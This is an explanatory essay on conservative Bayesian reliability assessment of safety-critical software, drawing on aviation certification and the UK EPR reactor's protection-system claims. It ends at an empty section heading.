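# What a conservative reliability assessment is worth when it does not support the desired claim

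## Conservative assessment and the argument that its failures are useful

In a conservative reliability assessment, an assessor calculates the highest failure probability consistent with what they know about a system and are prepared to defend, rather than a best estimate. Engineers use this method for systems whose failure can kill people, such as reactor protection systems, aircraft controls and, more recently, driverless cars. The developer or regulator then compares the calculated probability with a desired claim, for instance that the system will fail less than once in ten thousand uses. The probability is often too high to support the claim.

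Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argued in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a conservative assessment is useful even when it does not support the desired claim. Most of their paper concerns the road testing of driverless cars, and this argument takes up one sentence of the conclusion. They wrote that such an assessment helps people see more clearly how their evidence turns into an argument, find the gaps between that evidence and the claims they want to make, and therefore steer design and verification towards the evidence they lack. The third benefit depends on the second, because people can steer this work well only if they have identified the gaps correctly.

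### Safety cases

Such a calculation is used in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), on its page *Safety Case*, defines this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases* (2026), divides the structure into claims (the assertions), evidence (the facts) and arguments (the reasoning that connects the two).

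Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, work through a small example. The evidence is a report that a system passed N randomly chosen tests. The claim is a bound on its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails the next time it has to act. A statistical theory of testing supplies the argument. Writing the case down in this form reveals gaps. Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if earlier failures are ignored, so the evidence has to be N successes in a row and no other failures. The theory also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the tested software is the software that will run, and that the test oracle, the means of judging whether an outcome was correct, is sound. Each assumption becomes a claim that needs its own evidence. Where there is none yet, Bloomfield and Rushby would have the engineers insert a placeholder claim, "something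 missing here", which stays in the case as a reminder.

In the example, clarity, one of the three benefits, would mean that an outsider could follow a trail from the number in the claim back to the test report or expert judgement behind each part of it, and an opponent could name the step they reject. ONR's list of symptoms of a poor safety case includes trails that readers cannot follow and expert judgement without enough rigour or challenge.

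An assessment has revealed a gap only if we can say how large the gap is or what is missing. "We need more testing" is too vague, but "we need another 900 failure-free demands" or "we have no evidence that the oracle is sound" is specific enough. The gap should also be one that somebody didn't already know about.

Better steering is the hardest of the three to establish. Someone has to act differently partly because of the assessment, for example by adding a backup system, redesigning a test campaign or withdrawing a claim. A promise to act later is weak evidence of such a change. ONR warns its inspectors about shortfalls that a team could readily fix but defers to a forward action plan with uncertain timescales.

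An assessment can bring some of these benefits without the others. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, the plant's safety case required a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴ (one in ten thousand) from the software in the primary protection system. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the wider plant then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system stood behind the software, and the regulators accepted the weaker figure. Representative testing after licensing supported 10⁻³ at high confidence. The shortfall therefore redirected work, even though nobody had measured it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that it was unclear how confident the assessor was in 10⁻³, or how far confidence in 10⁻⁴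 fell short.

### Failure probabilities and prior beliefs

Software that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those circumstances recur exactly. Assessors still describe its failures with probability because they do not know which circumstances cause failure or when those circumstances will arise. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) summarises this uncertainty for a given operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use.

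The assessor also does not know the value of the pfd. Classical statistics deals with this by calculating how likely a test would be to expose a bad system. If the pfd were 10⁻³, the chance of surviving 4,600 independent demands without failure would be 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰, or about 1%. After such a run, an engineer can therefore state with roughly 99% classical confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³. The 99% describes the severity of the test, not the probability that the system is good.

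Bayesian inference does yield such a probability, but the assessor must begin with a prior, a distribution of belief over all the possible values of the pfd before testing starts. Bayes' theorem then reweights each value by how likely the test results would be if that value were true, to give the posterior. In this setting, "confidence" means the probability that the assessor gives to a claim.

Hardly anyone can honestly state a complete prior. As Salako and Zhao put it in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the distribution has to capture all of one's beliefs and nothing else. Instead, assessors usually choose a family of distributions that makes the algebra easy. For a pfd this is the beta family, with parameters a and b, which gives an expected pfd of a/(a + b + n) after n demands without failure. If n = 1,000, a uniform prior (a = b = 1) gives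 about 0.001, and the Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), also a standard choice, gives half that. With the same test evidence, a prior with a = 0.01 and b = 1 gives 0.00001, a hundred times lower than the uniform prior does.

The choice of prior would hardly matter if the tests had produced many failures. With 100 failures in 100,000 demands, all three priors would give results within about 1% of each other. But safety-critical systems rarely fail under test. Zhao and colleagues object to convenient priors because, when failures are few or absent, the conclusion is highly sensitive to assumptions that nobody justified.

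### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), developed by researchers at City, University of London, starts from what the assessor can defend, which might be a single statement such as "I am 80% confident that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁵", based on experience with similar systems and development practices. Such a statement is only a partial prior, because infinitely many distributions fit it. The analyst updates each of these distributions on the same test results by Bayes' theorem and reports the least favourable answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) describes the method as a search for the worst value across many inference problems. Theorems identify the worst prior, which usually puts all its probability on two or three points, so the analyst does not have to run infinitely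 many updates.

The simplest case has no test results in it. Suppose an assessor gives probability pL to the claim that the pfd is at most qL, and is sure that even if the claim is wrong the pfd is no worse than qH. The chance of failure on the next demand is then the average of the pfd over the assessor's beliefs. To make this average as large as those beliefs permit, put all the probability behind the claim at the very top of its range, at qL, and all the doubt at qH. The result is

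expected pfd ≤ pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues published the bound in 2011 for the harshest case, qH = 1, in which a wrong claim might mean a system that always fails. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, use the general form and apply it to a newly certified aircraft type, counting each flight as one demand. With qL = 10⁻⁹, pL = 99% and qH = 10⁻³ they get

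0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

which is ten thousand times worse than the claim. Practically all of it comes from the 1% doubt. If the engineers could show, with the same 99% confidence, that the aircraft would never fail at all, the bound would still be 10⁻⁵. Halving the doubt would halve it, and so would evidence that a mistaken claim could be only half as badly mistaken.

This is a fair illustration of steering, since it shows that a team should stop refining qL and work on the reasons the claim might be false. How far to trust the number itself is a separate question, because it is proportional to qH, and an assessor who could not rule out qH = 1 would have to report 0.01. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini accept that the parameters need an empirical basis, and suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims have been wrong, and how badly.

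The 2011 form of the bound is even stricter. To treat 10⁻³ as a conservative figure for the probability of failure on demand (pfd), an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues called this result disappointing and thought it unlikely to be of practical use. Adding evidence from operating experience makes the method usable.

The assessor in the earlier example is 80% confident in 10⁻⁵. If the system now completes 1,000 demands without failure, the analyst has to try every possible placement of the remaining 20% of belief, because the partial prior does not specify it. The table shows the results for four placements, all with the 80% at 10⁻⁵.

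| pfd at which the doubtful 20% sits | Expected pfd before operation | Expected pfd after 1,000 failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000028 | 0.000027 |
| 0.0011 | 0.00023 | 0.000094 |
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.000010 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.000010 |

Before operation, the bottom row, where the system always fails, is the worst case. After operation it no longer matters, because such a system could not survive even one demand. The most damaging doubt then concerns a pfd of about one in a thousand, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the system could quite easily have survived the run. No other placement of the doubt gives a result noticeably worse than 0.000094, which is why Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini estimate that a 10⁻⁴ bound requires about 1,000 accident-free demands.

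The algebra also gives a rule of thumb that, after n failure-free demands, the doubt adds at most about 0.37 × (1 − pL)/pL ÷ n to the original qL. Ten thousand demands would bring the bound in this example below 0.00002, but no number of demands would bring it below 0.00001. A more ambitious claim would have helped little early on. With 80% confidence in 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁵, the bound after 1,000 demands would be 0.000084 instead of 0.000094.

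One objection to conservative assessment is that the worst prior depends on the length of the test, so nobody could have deliberately held it beforehand, and a decision should not rest on beliefs that no real assessor has. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, concede the premise but reply that the assessor could have held those beliefs without contradicting anything in the partial prior, and that the resulting doubts would then have been justified. Someone who finds the worst prior absurd can exclude it by stating the belief that rules it out and the evidence for that belief. This seems right, and it is perhaps the best case for the clarity that Zhao and colleagues promise, because it moves the disagreement from the result to a specific missing premise.

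However, the guarantee is narrower than the word "conservative" suggests. It covers one measure of reliability at a time. When Zhao and colleagues used the prior that is worst for the expected failure rate to compute confidence in a bound, the results were too optimistic. The guarantee also covers only the data and statistical model used in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad studied a classifier that can fail by false alarm or by missed detection, and asked how much failure-free operation would restore confidence after a single failure. In one of their scenarios, two analyses were both conservative in the technical sense, but the one that ignored the type of failure required about a thousandth as much operation as the one that took it into account.

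### Why an assessment can fall short

A shortfall can mean that the system is not good enough, that evidence is missing, or that the bound is looser than the evidence warrants. These explanations call for quite different responses, and readers cannot distinguish between them from the number alone.

An assessment may fall short of the desired claim because the system is not good enough. Failures under test are the plainest sign of this, and the remedy is to change the design or ask less of the system. Without failures, there is little evidence to judge the system by. After only 100 failure-free demands, the assessor with 80% confidence in 10⁻⁵ can report nothing better than 0.00085. That figure would be the same for a flawless system and for one with a pfd of one in a thousand, which would get through 100 demands nine times out of ten, so the shortfall alone does not show that the system is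 inadequate.

In that situation the team lacks evidence, and it can use CBI to calculate that it needs about 900 more failure-free demands to support a bound of 10⁻⁴. If the desired claim were 10⁻⁶, testing would never close the gap, because the partial prior gives no reason to believe in anything better than 10⁻⁵. Before testing, the team would have to find grounds for a stronger belief, either in the design or in its verification. Simply extending the test campaign would waste money. It is very useful to learn this early, and people can easily miss it when they count tests.

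The remaining possibility, that the assessor stated less than the evidence supports, is harder for the 2020 argument to accommodate. A CBI bound is exact for the beliefs the assessor stated, but people often understate what their evidence supports. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own result. After a very long run without failure, they observe, most experts would come to believe in a pfd well below the original claim, but the simple bound does not allow it. They examine a fix in which the expert adds a belief that the system may be fault-free, meaning that it contains no design fault that could cause the failure. This is stronger than "failure-free", which means only that nobody has seen a failure. Simple functions, a simple design and some formal verification might support such a belief.

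Specifying how much of an expert's confidence is belief that the system is fault-free can greatly reduce the bound. Suppose an expert has 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.0005 and then sees 1,000 failure-free demands. The simple bound is 0.000504. With the same tests and overall confidence, the bound falls to 0.000189 if 50 of those 99 percentage points stand for belief that the system is fault-free, and to 0.000032 if 90 of them do. An expert who had good grounds for the 90% and left it out would report a figure sixteen times too pessimistic, and the apparent gap would be an artefact of that omission.

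The British nuclear industry's Safety Directors Forum, in *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), calls over-conservatism a potential enemy of safety. If three factors multiplied together in a radiation-dose calculation are each ten times worse than the best estimate, the result is a thousand times worse. The resulting shortfalls can lead to extra inspections, which expose maintenance workers to real radiation to reduce a risk that comes mainly from the assumptions. They can also delay the removal of a hazard or hide the weaknesses that matter. The guide is about hand-picked assumptions, not CBI, which avoids this compounding by looking for one worst case across all the stated beliefs together. But the compounding can return when engineers feed worst-case figures for several subsystems into the safety case for a whole plant, which is the use Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues designed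 their bound for.

A team needs to diagnose a shortfall before acting on it. Salako and Muhammad describe a procedure that can do this, which they call belief refinement. The assessor adds more detailed beliefs as evidence comes to justify them, and recomputes the worst case each time. The bound was loose if it improves sharply when the assessor states a belief that existing evidence already supported, whereas evidence was missing if the bound improves only with new tests or verification. A team that skips this step may run thousands more test demands when a written argument from verification it has already done would have been enough.

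## Airliners: a failure rate of one in a billion hours

Aviation rules in the United States and Europe require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems, those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of a type. The aircraft of a modern type make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in total, each lasting about 90 minutes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that this means a failure rate no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion hours.

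Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this requirement reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of suffering one such failure from a given system, and an aircraft has many systems. The problem was that people began to speak of the requirement as if it had been met. In the 1980s, manufacturers were introducing fly-by-wire, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a 2025 talk to a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP WG 10.4), Strigini recalls that Littlewood started asking how Airbus sales talk had turned the 10⁻⁹ requirement into a claimed fact.

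### Why testing cannot supply the evidence

Suppose an assessor has no prior opinion about a system and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini derived the chance that it will survive a further t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After any failure-free run, then, the system has an even chance of lasting as long again. For the assessor to conclude that it has an even chance of running another 10⁹ hours without failure, it must already have run for 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would take more than a century. An even chance is also weak assurance, and a 90% chance would require a test nine times longer, or about a thousand years with 1,000 copies.

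A different prior does not help much unless it is very strong. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand hours. That assessor must more or less believe in that reliability before the test starts.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion with classical statistics in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. They calculated that 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before one failed.

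They also considered a possible short cut, using a statistical model to extrapolate the improvement as programmers fix faults found in testing. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and they would wait an average of 340,000 years for the last one to appear. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each further improvement takes longer. Installing several separately written programs does not avoid the problem either, because in experiments such programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

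### What the shortfall changed

Regulators had already accepted that they could not get a reliable failure rate for software. By 1992, the committee responsible for DO-178, the aviation industry's software guidelines, had concluded that no available method could estimate the probability of remaining software errors with enough confidence, so the guidelines set no figure for it. Developers instead meet a list of objectives for specifying, reviewing and testing their software. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) count 71 objectives for the most critical software under the current version, DO-178C, and 26 for the least critical of the four levels they list.

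The aircraft's systems have a numerical target, but regulators do not ask developers to demonstrate that the software meets it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI, misreads this arrangement when it cites DO-178 as proof that verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds are possible for highly complex systems.

Littlewood and Strigini did not think good practice and documentation were a sufficient substitute. They preferred to design the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software being so reliable. British nuclear guidance did this by assuming that safety-critical software could never have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻⁴. Where a computer offers something new, such as protection against pilot error, Littlewood and Strigini wanted the decision about using it to weigh that benefit against the much lower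 reliability that anyone could demonstrate.

The 1993 calculations therefore gave a good measure of the evidence gap, which was several orders of magnitude, but had little effect on certification. Civil aviation regulators still do not ask for a statistical demonstration. The calculations mainly influenced researchers, who spent the following decades looking for a claim that the available evidence could support.

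### Prior confidence that the software is fault-free

Airliners are very safe, so the people who certify them must be relying on something besides test hours. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, suggested how to express it. Reviews, analysis and proof do not measure a failure rate. Their purpose is to ensure that the software has no faults, and for a simple enough product they may succeed. An assessor can therefore use them to support a probability, p, that the software is fault-free. If it does have a fault, let q be its pfd, counting each flight as one demand. The chance of surviving n flights is then

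p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as the flights accumulate. With p at 90%, there is at least a 90% chance that the software will never cause a catastrophic failure, however long the fleet flies. This is arguably what the rule means by a failure that nobody expects. An assessor relying on a failure rate alone would have to show a pfd of about 10⁻⁵ to get the same assurance, even for a system that faces only 10,000 demands in its life.

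Few regulators would accept p by itself. If the software turned out to be in the unlucky 10% and failed on one flight in a hundred, passengers would be in serious danger. Failure-free operation addresses this. After r flights without failure, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of surviving n more as

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ⁺ⁿ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ]

The assessor does not know q, so Strigini and Povyakalo use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) and choose the value that gives the worst prediction, which is again an intermediate one. They prove that a more complicated belief about the faulty case cannot give a worse prediction.

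For long runs, the result depends only on p and on how far ahead the assessor wants to look compared with what has already happened. Working through the formula gives these worst-case chances of no failure:

| Prior confidence that the software is fault-free | Next period as long as the past one | Ten times as long | A hundred times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
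| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |

Bloomfield and Rushby write that with 95% prior confidence, n hours without failure make another 10 × n failure-free hours likely. The assessor with no prior opinion would put the chance of getting through those further hours without failure at only one in eleven.

This is a large improvement, but almost all of it comes from the prior. The assessor was already 95% sure that the system would never fail, and the failure-free operation raised this to 96.4%. The figure for a hundred times as long is only about one percentage point lower, so there is nothing special about a factor of ten. Failure-free operation does far more to limit the risk on the next flight. Before any flights, an assessor with 5% doubt cannot rule out a 5% chance of disaster on the first one. After 1,000 failure-free flights, the worst-case chance of disaster on the next is about 0.002%.

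The conservative treatment of q matters because a prior that seems pessimistic can be misleading. An assessor might assume that, if the software is faulty, every value of q is equally likely, which implies that faulty software fails half the time on average. Software that failed so often would almost always fail early, so a short failure-free run would make the assessor far too confident. Strigini and Povyakalo compare this prior with the worst case and find its predictions much too optimistic.

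### Bootstrapping: extending the claim in stages

A factor of ten is still not enough to certify an airliner for life, because flight tests might provide 1,000 flights and the type may make a billion. Rushby and colleagues argue that when an aircraft enters service, certifiers need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Under this approach, which researchers call bootstrapping, those months become evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet if they pass without failure.

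For example, ten aircraft making five flights a day would complete about 9,000 flights in six months, which is within ten times the 1,000 test flights. If each stage had ten times as many flights as everything before it, six stages would take the fleet past a billion flights. The risk over the whole life of the aircraft type is never more than the original 5% chance that the software had a fault. The 3.6% risks for the six stages can't be added to give a total of about 20%, because each applies to a different value of q and the software has only one. On this basis, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that about 10⁴ hours of testing might be adequate, whereas testing alone would need 10⁹.

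Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini turned this idea into a planning method in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), with driverless vehicles as their example. They define a confidence horizon, the amount of future operation for which the chance of no accident stays above a chosen level. If prior confidence that the system is fault-free is 90%, and the chance of no accident must stay above about 95%, the horizon is roughly five times the operation so far. A fixed fleet that has run safely for two months can therefore run for about another ten.

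A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the horizon in calendar time is √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the period already completed. In one hypothetical case, an operator runs five industrial vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The horizon drops at once to about 10 months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. Here a conservative calculation does guide a decision, because the operator can adjust the fleet's growth to the evidence available.

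A single failure invalidates the argument, because the probability that the software is fault-free becomes zero and the assessor has said nothing reassuring about faulty software. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, because it matches normal practice. When a product with a reputation for sound design fails in a way that may be due to its design, people take it out of service until they have found and fixed the fault, or have shown that it was harmless or that the cause lay elsewhere. In his slides *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby gives the example of the Boeing 787, which regulators grounded in 2013 after battery failures. He calls the whole account a rational reconstruction of how aircraft software certification works.

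### Doubt about a certified claim

The Boeing 737 MAX fits the reconstruction less well. It entered service in May 2017 and flew for about seventeen months without a fatal accident. In October 2018, a false reading from one sensor caused the flight-control software on a Lion Air aircraft to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea. Under the staged argument, confidence in the type should have collapsed that day. But airlines kept flying it until March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in a similar way and regulators grounded the fleet. The two accidents killed 346 people. Bootstrapping may therefore work better as advice to regulators than as a description of what they do.

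Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, responds that failures of the assurance process do not invalidate the analysis. He says the software involved, MCAS, appears to have violated every principle of safety engineering and assurance, and he thinks better safety cases would have exposed this. He may be right, but an assessor deciding whether to certify a new type does not know whether somebody has misapplied the process, and has to allow for that possibility in p, as well as for honest mistakes in a sound process.

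In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) argue that risk assessment should account for doubt about any claim of extreme safety. In the slides for their 2024 paper, they apply the simple bound to an assessor who is 90% confident in an accident probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight but can put no limit on the probability if that figure is wrong. The risk on the first flight could then be as high as 0.1. Nobody expects one new airliner in ten to crash on its first flight, but large errors do happen. Bishop and colleagues (2022) recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly, and that the original control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Both had been through expensive development and verification.

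Bishop and colleagues also consider why regulators treat a verified claim as simply true. Doing so is easier, and few officials would want to defend an approach that admits doubt, because critics could call it gambling with people's lives. Many people accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, but are uneasy when that probability is itself uncertain. In practice, regulators allow for error by monitoring aircraft in service and ordering repairs when they find dangerous flaws. The formal claim leaves out this allowance for error, so nobody can use it to decide how much monitoring is enough or how quickly a fleet should grow.

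### Backup claims

An assessor can reduce the early risk by preparing a backup claim, a more modest claim that they hold with higher confidence and that still stands if the main one is wrong. Strigini observes that safety analyses often already contain the material for this. An engineer might claim an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ and also have separate facts that would support 10⁻⁴. Those facts would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see them. Strigini thinks the regulators are right, and the arithmetic supports his view.

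Take his example of an assessor who is 90% confident in 10⁻⁷ per flight and believes that, if this is wrong, the probability could be as high as 10⁻². The bound for the first flight is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

Now suppose the assessor can also say that, even if the main claim is wrong, there is a 95% chance that the probability is no worse than 10⁻⁴. The doubtful 10% then splits into 9.5% at 10⁻⁴ and 0.5% at 10⁻²:

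0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.095 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.005 × 10⁻² ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵

The backup claim has cut the bound to about a seventeenth. The benefit is temporary, however, as the conservative calculation shows when failure-free flights accumulate:

| Failure-free flights so far | Bound for the next flight, main claim only | Bound with the backup claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| 100 | 0.00039 | 0.000028 |
| 1,000 | 0.000039 | 0.000011 |
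| 10,000 | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |

By 10,000 flights, experience has ruled out the failure rates that the backup claim was guarding against. The backup claim is therefore useful mainly in the first months of service, when there is little other evidence. The calculation also assumes that the backup claim would still hold if the main claim were false. If both rest on the same mistaken hazard analysis, the 95% is worth much less, so an assessor has to argue that the two claims are separate, using evidence about the particular system.

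Strigini's 2025 talk nearly restates the argument that he, Zhao and others made in 2020. He said that a formal probabilistic argument can show that a claim is outlandish and that a similar one could possibly be proved, usually after making it more modest and finding evidence that the argument shows to be necessary. Aviation supports the first part well. Nobody could demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour before service, but "probably no catastrophic failure in the next six months" could be demonstrated, given good grounds for p.

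The calculations assume that the aircraft and its operating conditions do not change, which is rarely true. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of December 2025, accepts this but argues that the calculation is still a useful check, because a claim that fails under ideal assumptions will also fail under real ones. This argument supports using the calculation to reject claims, but it does not help a developer who wants to rely on a favourable result.

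### Can anyone check the prior confidence?

The staged argument depends on p, which is somebody's judgement. Strigini and Povyakalo themselves point out that experts judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and may never learn the true failure rate of the good ones. This leads to the objection that the method replaces an unprovable claim about failure rates with another about faults.

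Past systems can provide a check, and the amount of evidence required is realistic. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that if a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous products, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eighteen successes would therefore justify a 95% chance of success, and eighteen comparable products are much easier to obtain than a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini found this result disappointing, because a 5% chance of failure seemed far too high for a system that must be almost perfect. In the later work, however, 95% confidence that the software is fault-free is enough to begin cautious operation.

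Deciding what counts as comparable is harder. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether building an automatic landing system resembles building a fly-by-wire system, and noted that no measure of similarity exists. An old product that never failed may also still have had faults. Strigini and Povyakalo allow for this by assuming a very small pfd instead of zero, which makes little difference as long as the predictions do not extend too far.

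In 2014, Rushby and colleagues proposed two ways to do the check for DO-178C. The first was to ask certifiers how many systems, out of 100 that had met a given group of objectives, would ever suffer a failure from the type of flaw those objectives address. The second was to count the systems in service that had never shown such a failure. They acknowledged weaknesses in both methods. The paper is a plan for experiments and contains no results.

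People quote the absence of accidents more often than any other part of the record. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. This is encouraging, but it does not give a value for p. It omits how many separate systems the record covers and how long each has flown, and software can contain a dangerous fault for years without causing a crash.

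The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. Rushby explains that DO-178C covers whether software meets its requirements, while a separate document, ARP 4754A, covers whether those requirements are safe. MCAS broadly did what its designers had specified, so the 737 MAX accidents need not count against DO-178. Strigini and Povyakalo, however, define a fault as anything that would make the software violate safety requirements in use. By that definition MCAS was faulty, and anyone estimating p from past aircraft would have to include it.

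Airworthiness directives, the orders that regulators issue when they find an unsafe condition in a certified aircraft, may provide better data. They would reveal flaws that somebody caught before an accident. In 2013 Strigini and Povyakalo wrote that nobody had systematically collected failure data on comparable software, and suggested that companies with good internal records might be the first to use their method. In June 2025 Strigini listed an analysis of airworthiness directives as a future report.

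## The UK EPR reactor: an unsupported claim that changed the design

Britain's nuclear regulator, unlike aviation regulators, asks developers to put a failure probability on software. In 2009 it challenged the figures for the EPR, a pressurised water reactor that the French energy company EDF and the manufacturer AREVA planned to build at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. The companies lowered their claims and added a third protection system to the design. The regulator was then part of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety authority, and became the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in 2011.

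A reactor's protection system watches measurements such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they leave their safe range. The EPR's main Protection System ran on a computer platform called Teleperm XS. A second computer system, the Safety Automation System, could also shut the reactor down, and ran on a Siemens platform called SPPA-T2000. In their risk analysis, EDF and AREVA gave the first platform a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁵ and the second a pfd of 10⁻⁴. If the two fail independently, both will fail on the same demand with probability

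10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹

In the Health and Safety Executive's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, the inspector wrote that the two platform figures would prove "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". A technical contractor working for the regulator called the combined figure unrealistic and noted that the companies' safety report did not discuss combined failure. The safety report also rarely cited evidence for its claims, so the regulator could not trace where the numbers came from, and the contractor sent 103 questions.

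### The limit on claims for software

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a guide for inspectors, gives 10⁻⁴ as the lowest pfd that anyone can justifiably claim for a computer-based safety system with current techniques. The guide's starting point for complex technology is a pfd of about 0.1, and claiming a lower one requires two kinds of support. One is "production excellence", meaning that the developers followed the best available practice from specification to commissioning. The other is "independent confidence building", in which people with no connection to the suppliers examine and test the finished software.

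The limit is deliberately cautious. The international standard IEC 61508 associates its highest level of software integrity with a pfd between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, but British inspectors credit such a system with only 10⁻⁴, the worse end of that range. The guide justifies this because the available techniques are immature and the systems are complex and novel, and because a failure could release very large amounts of radioactive material. It allows that better software engineering might one day support a lower figure. The expert group advising France's nuclear regulator used the same limit.

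The regulator's limit is a general judgement about what anyone can demonstrate, and it is the same for an excellent system as for one that barely qualifies. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) instead starts from an assessor's beliefs about a particular system. The limit can show that a claim of 10⁻⁵ is ten times too ambitious, but not whether the system is unreliable or merely lacks evidence. Nobody had evidence that Teleperm XS was worse than 10⁻⁵.

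Two computer systems may fail on the same demands, for instance because their designers misunderstood the same requirement. The guide calls it an open question, despite significant research, whether anyone can demonstrate enough independence between two such systems to multiply their failure probabilities. Where a plant needs better than 10⁻⁴, inspectors would ideally like the second line of protection to be a simple hardware system. They will consider two different computer systems, but only with a special justification that includes an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail together.

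The claim for the EPR's main system was therefore ten times beyond the limit, and the claim for its backup was exactly at it. The gap was larger for the combined figure of 10⁻⁹. Without a special case for independence, EDF and AREVA had no basis in the guidance for claiming better than 10⁻⁴ for the pair, which is 100,000 times worse.

### No room to lower the figures

The Health and Safety Executive compared the EPR with Sizewell B, Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor, which could tolerate a weaker reliability figure for its software. The claim for Sizewell B's computer system was 10⁻⁴ when it stood alone. For the most frequent faults, the claim for the computer and its backup together was 10⁻⁷. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation guide, this combined figure typically came from 10⁻³ for the computer and 10⁻⁴ for the backup, which used magnetic logic elements called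 laddics and ran no software. EDF and AREVA were claiming a combined reliability a hundred times better from two computer systems. As far as the regulator knew, Siemens had not developed one of them to nuclear protection standards.

EDF and AREVA ran a sensitivity study to test whether they could lower their figures too. They put less demanding figures for the computer platforms into the plant's risk model and recalculated the results. There was unlikely to be any margin to do so, because more credible figures raised the estimated risk significantly, to levels close to or above the regulator's Basic Safety Levels, the limits that a new nuclear facility should at least meet.

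As a simplified example, suppose a fault that requires a shutdown happens once a year. With a combined pfd of 10⁻⁹, both systems would fail to respond about once in a billion years. With 10⁻⁴, they would fail about once in ten thousand years. A real risk model includes many kinds of fault and other means of protection, so the change in total risk is smaller, but the companies still had to find much stronger evidence for the claim or add protection to the plant.

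### The regulatory issue and the redesign

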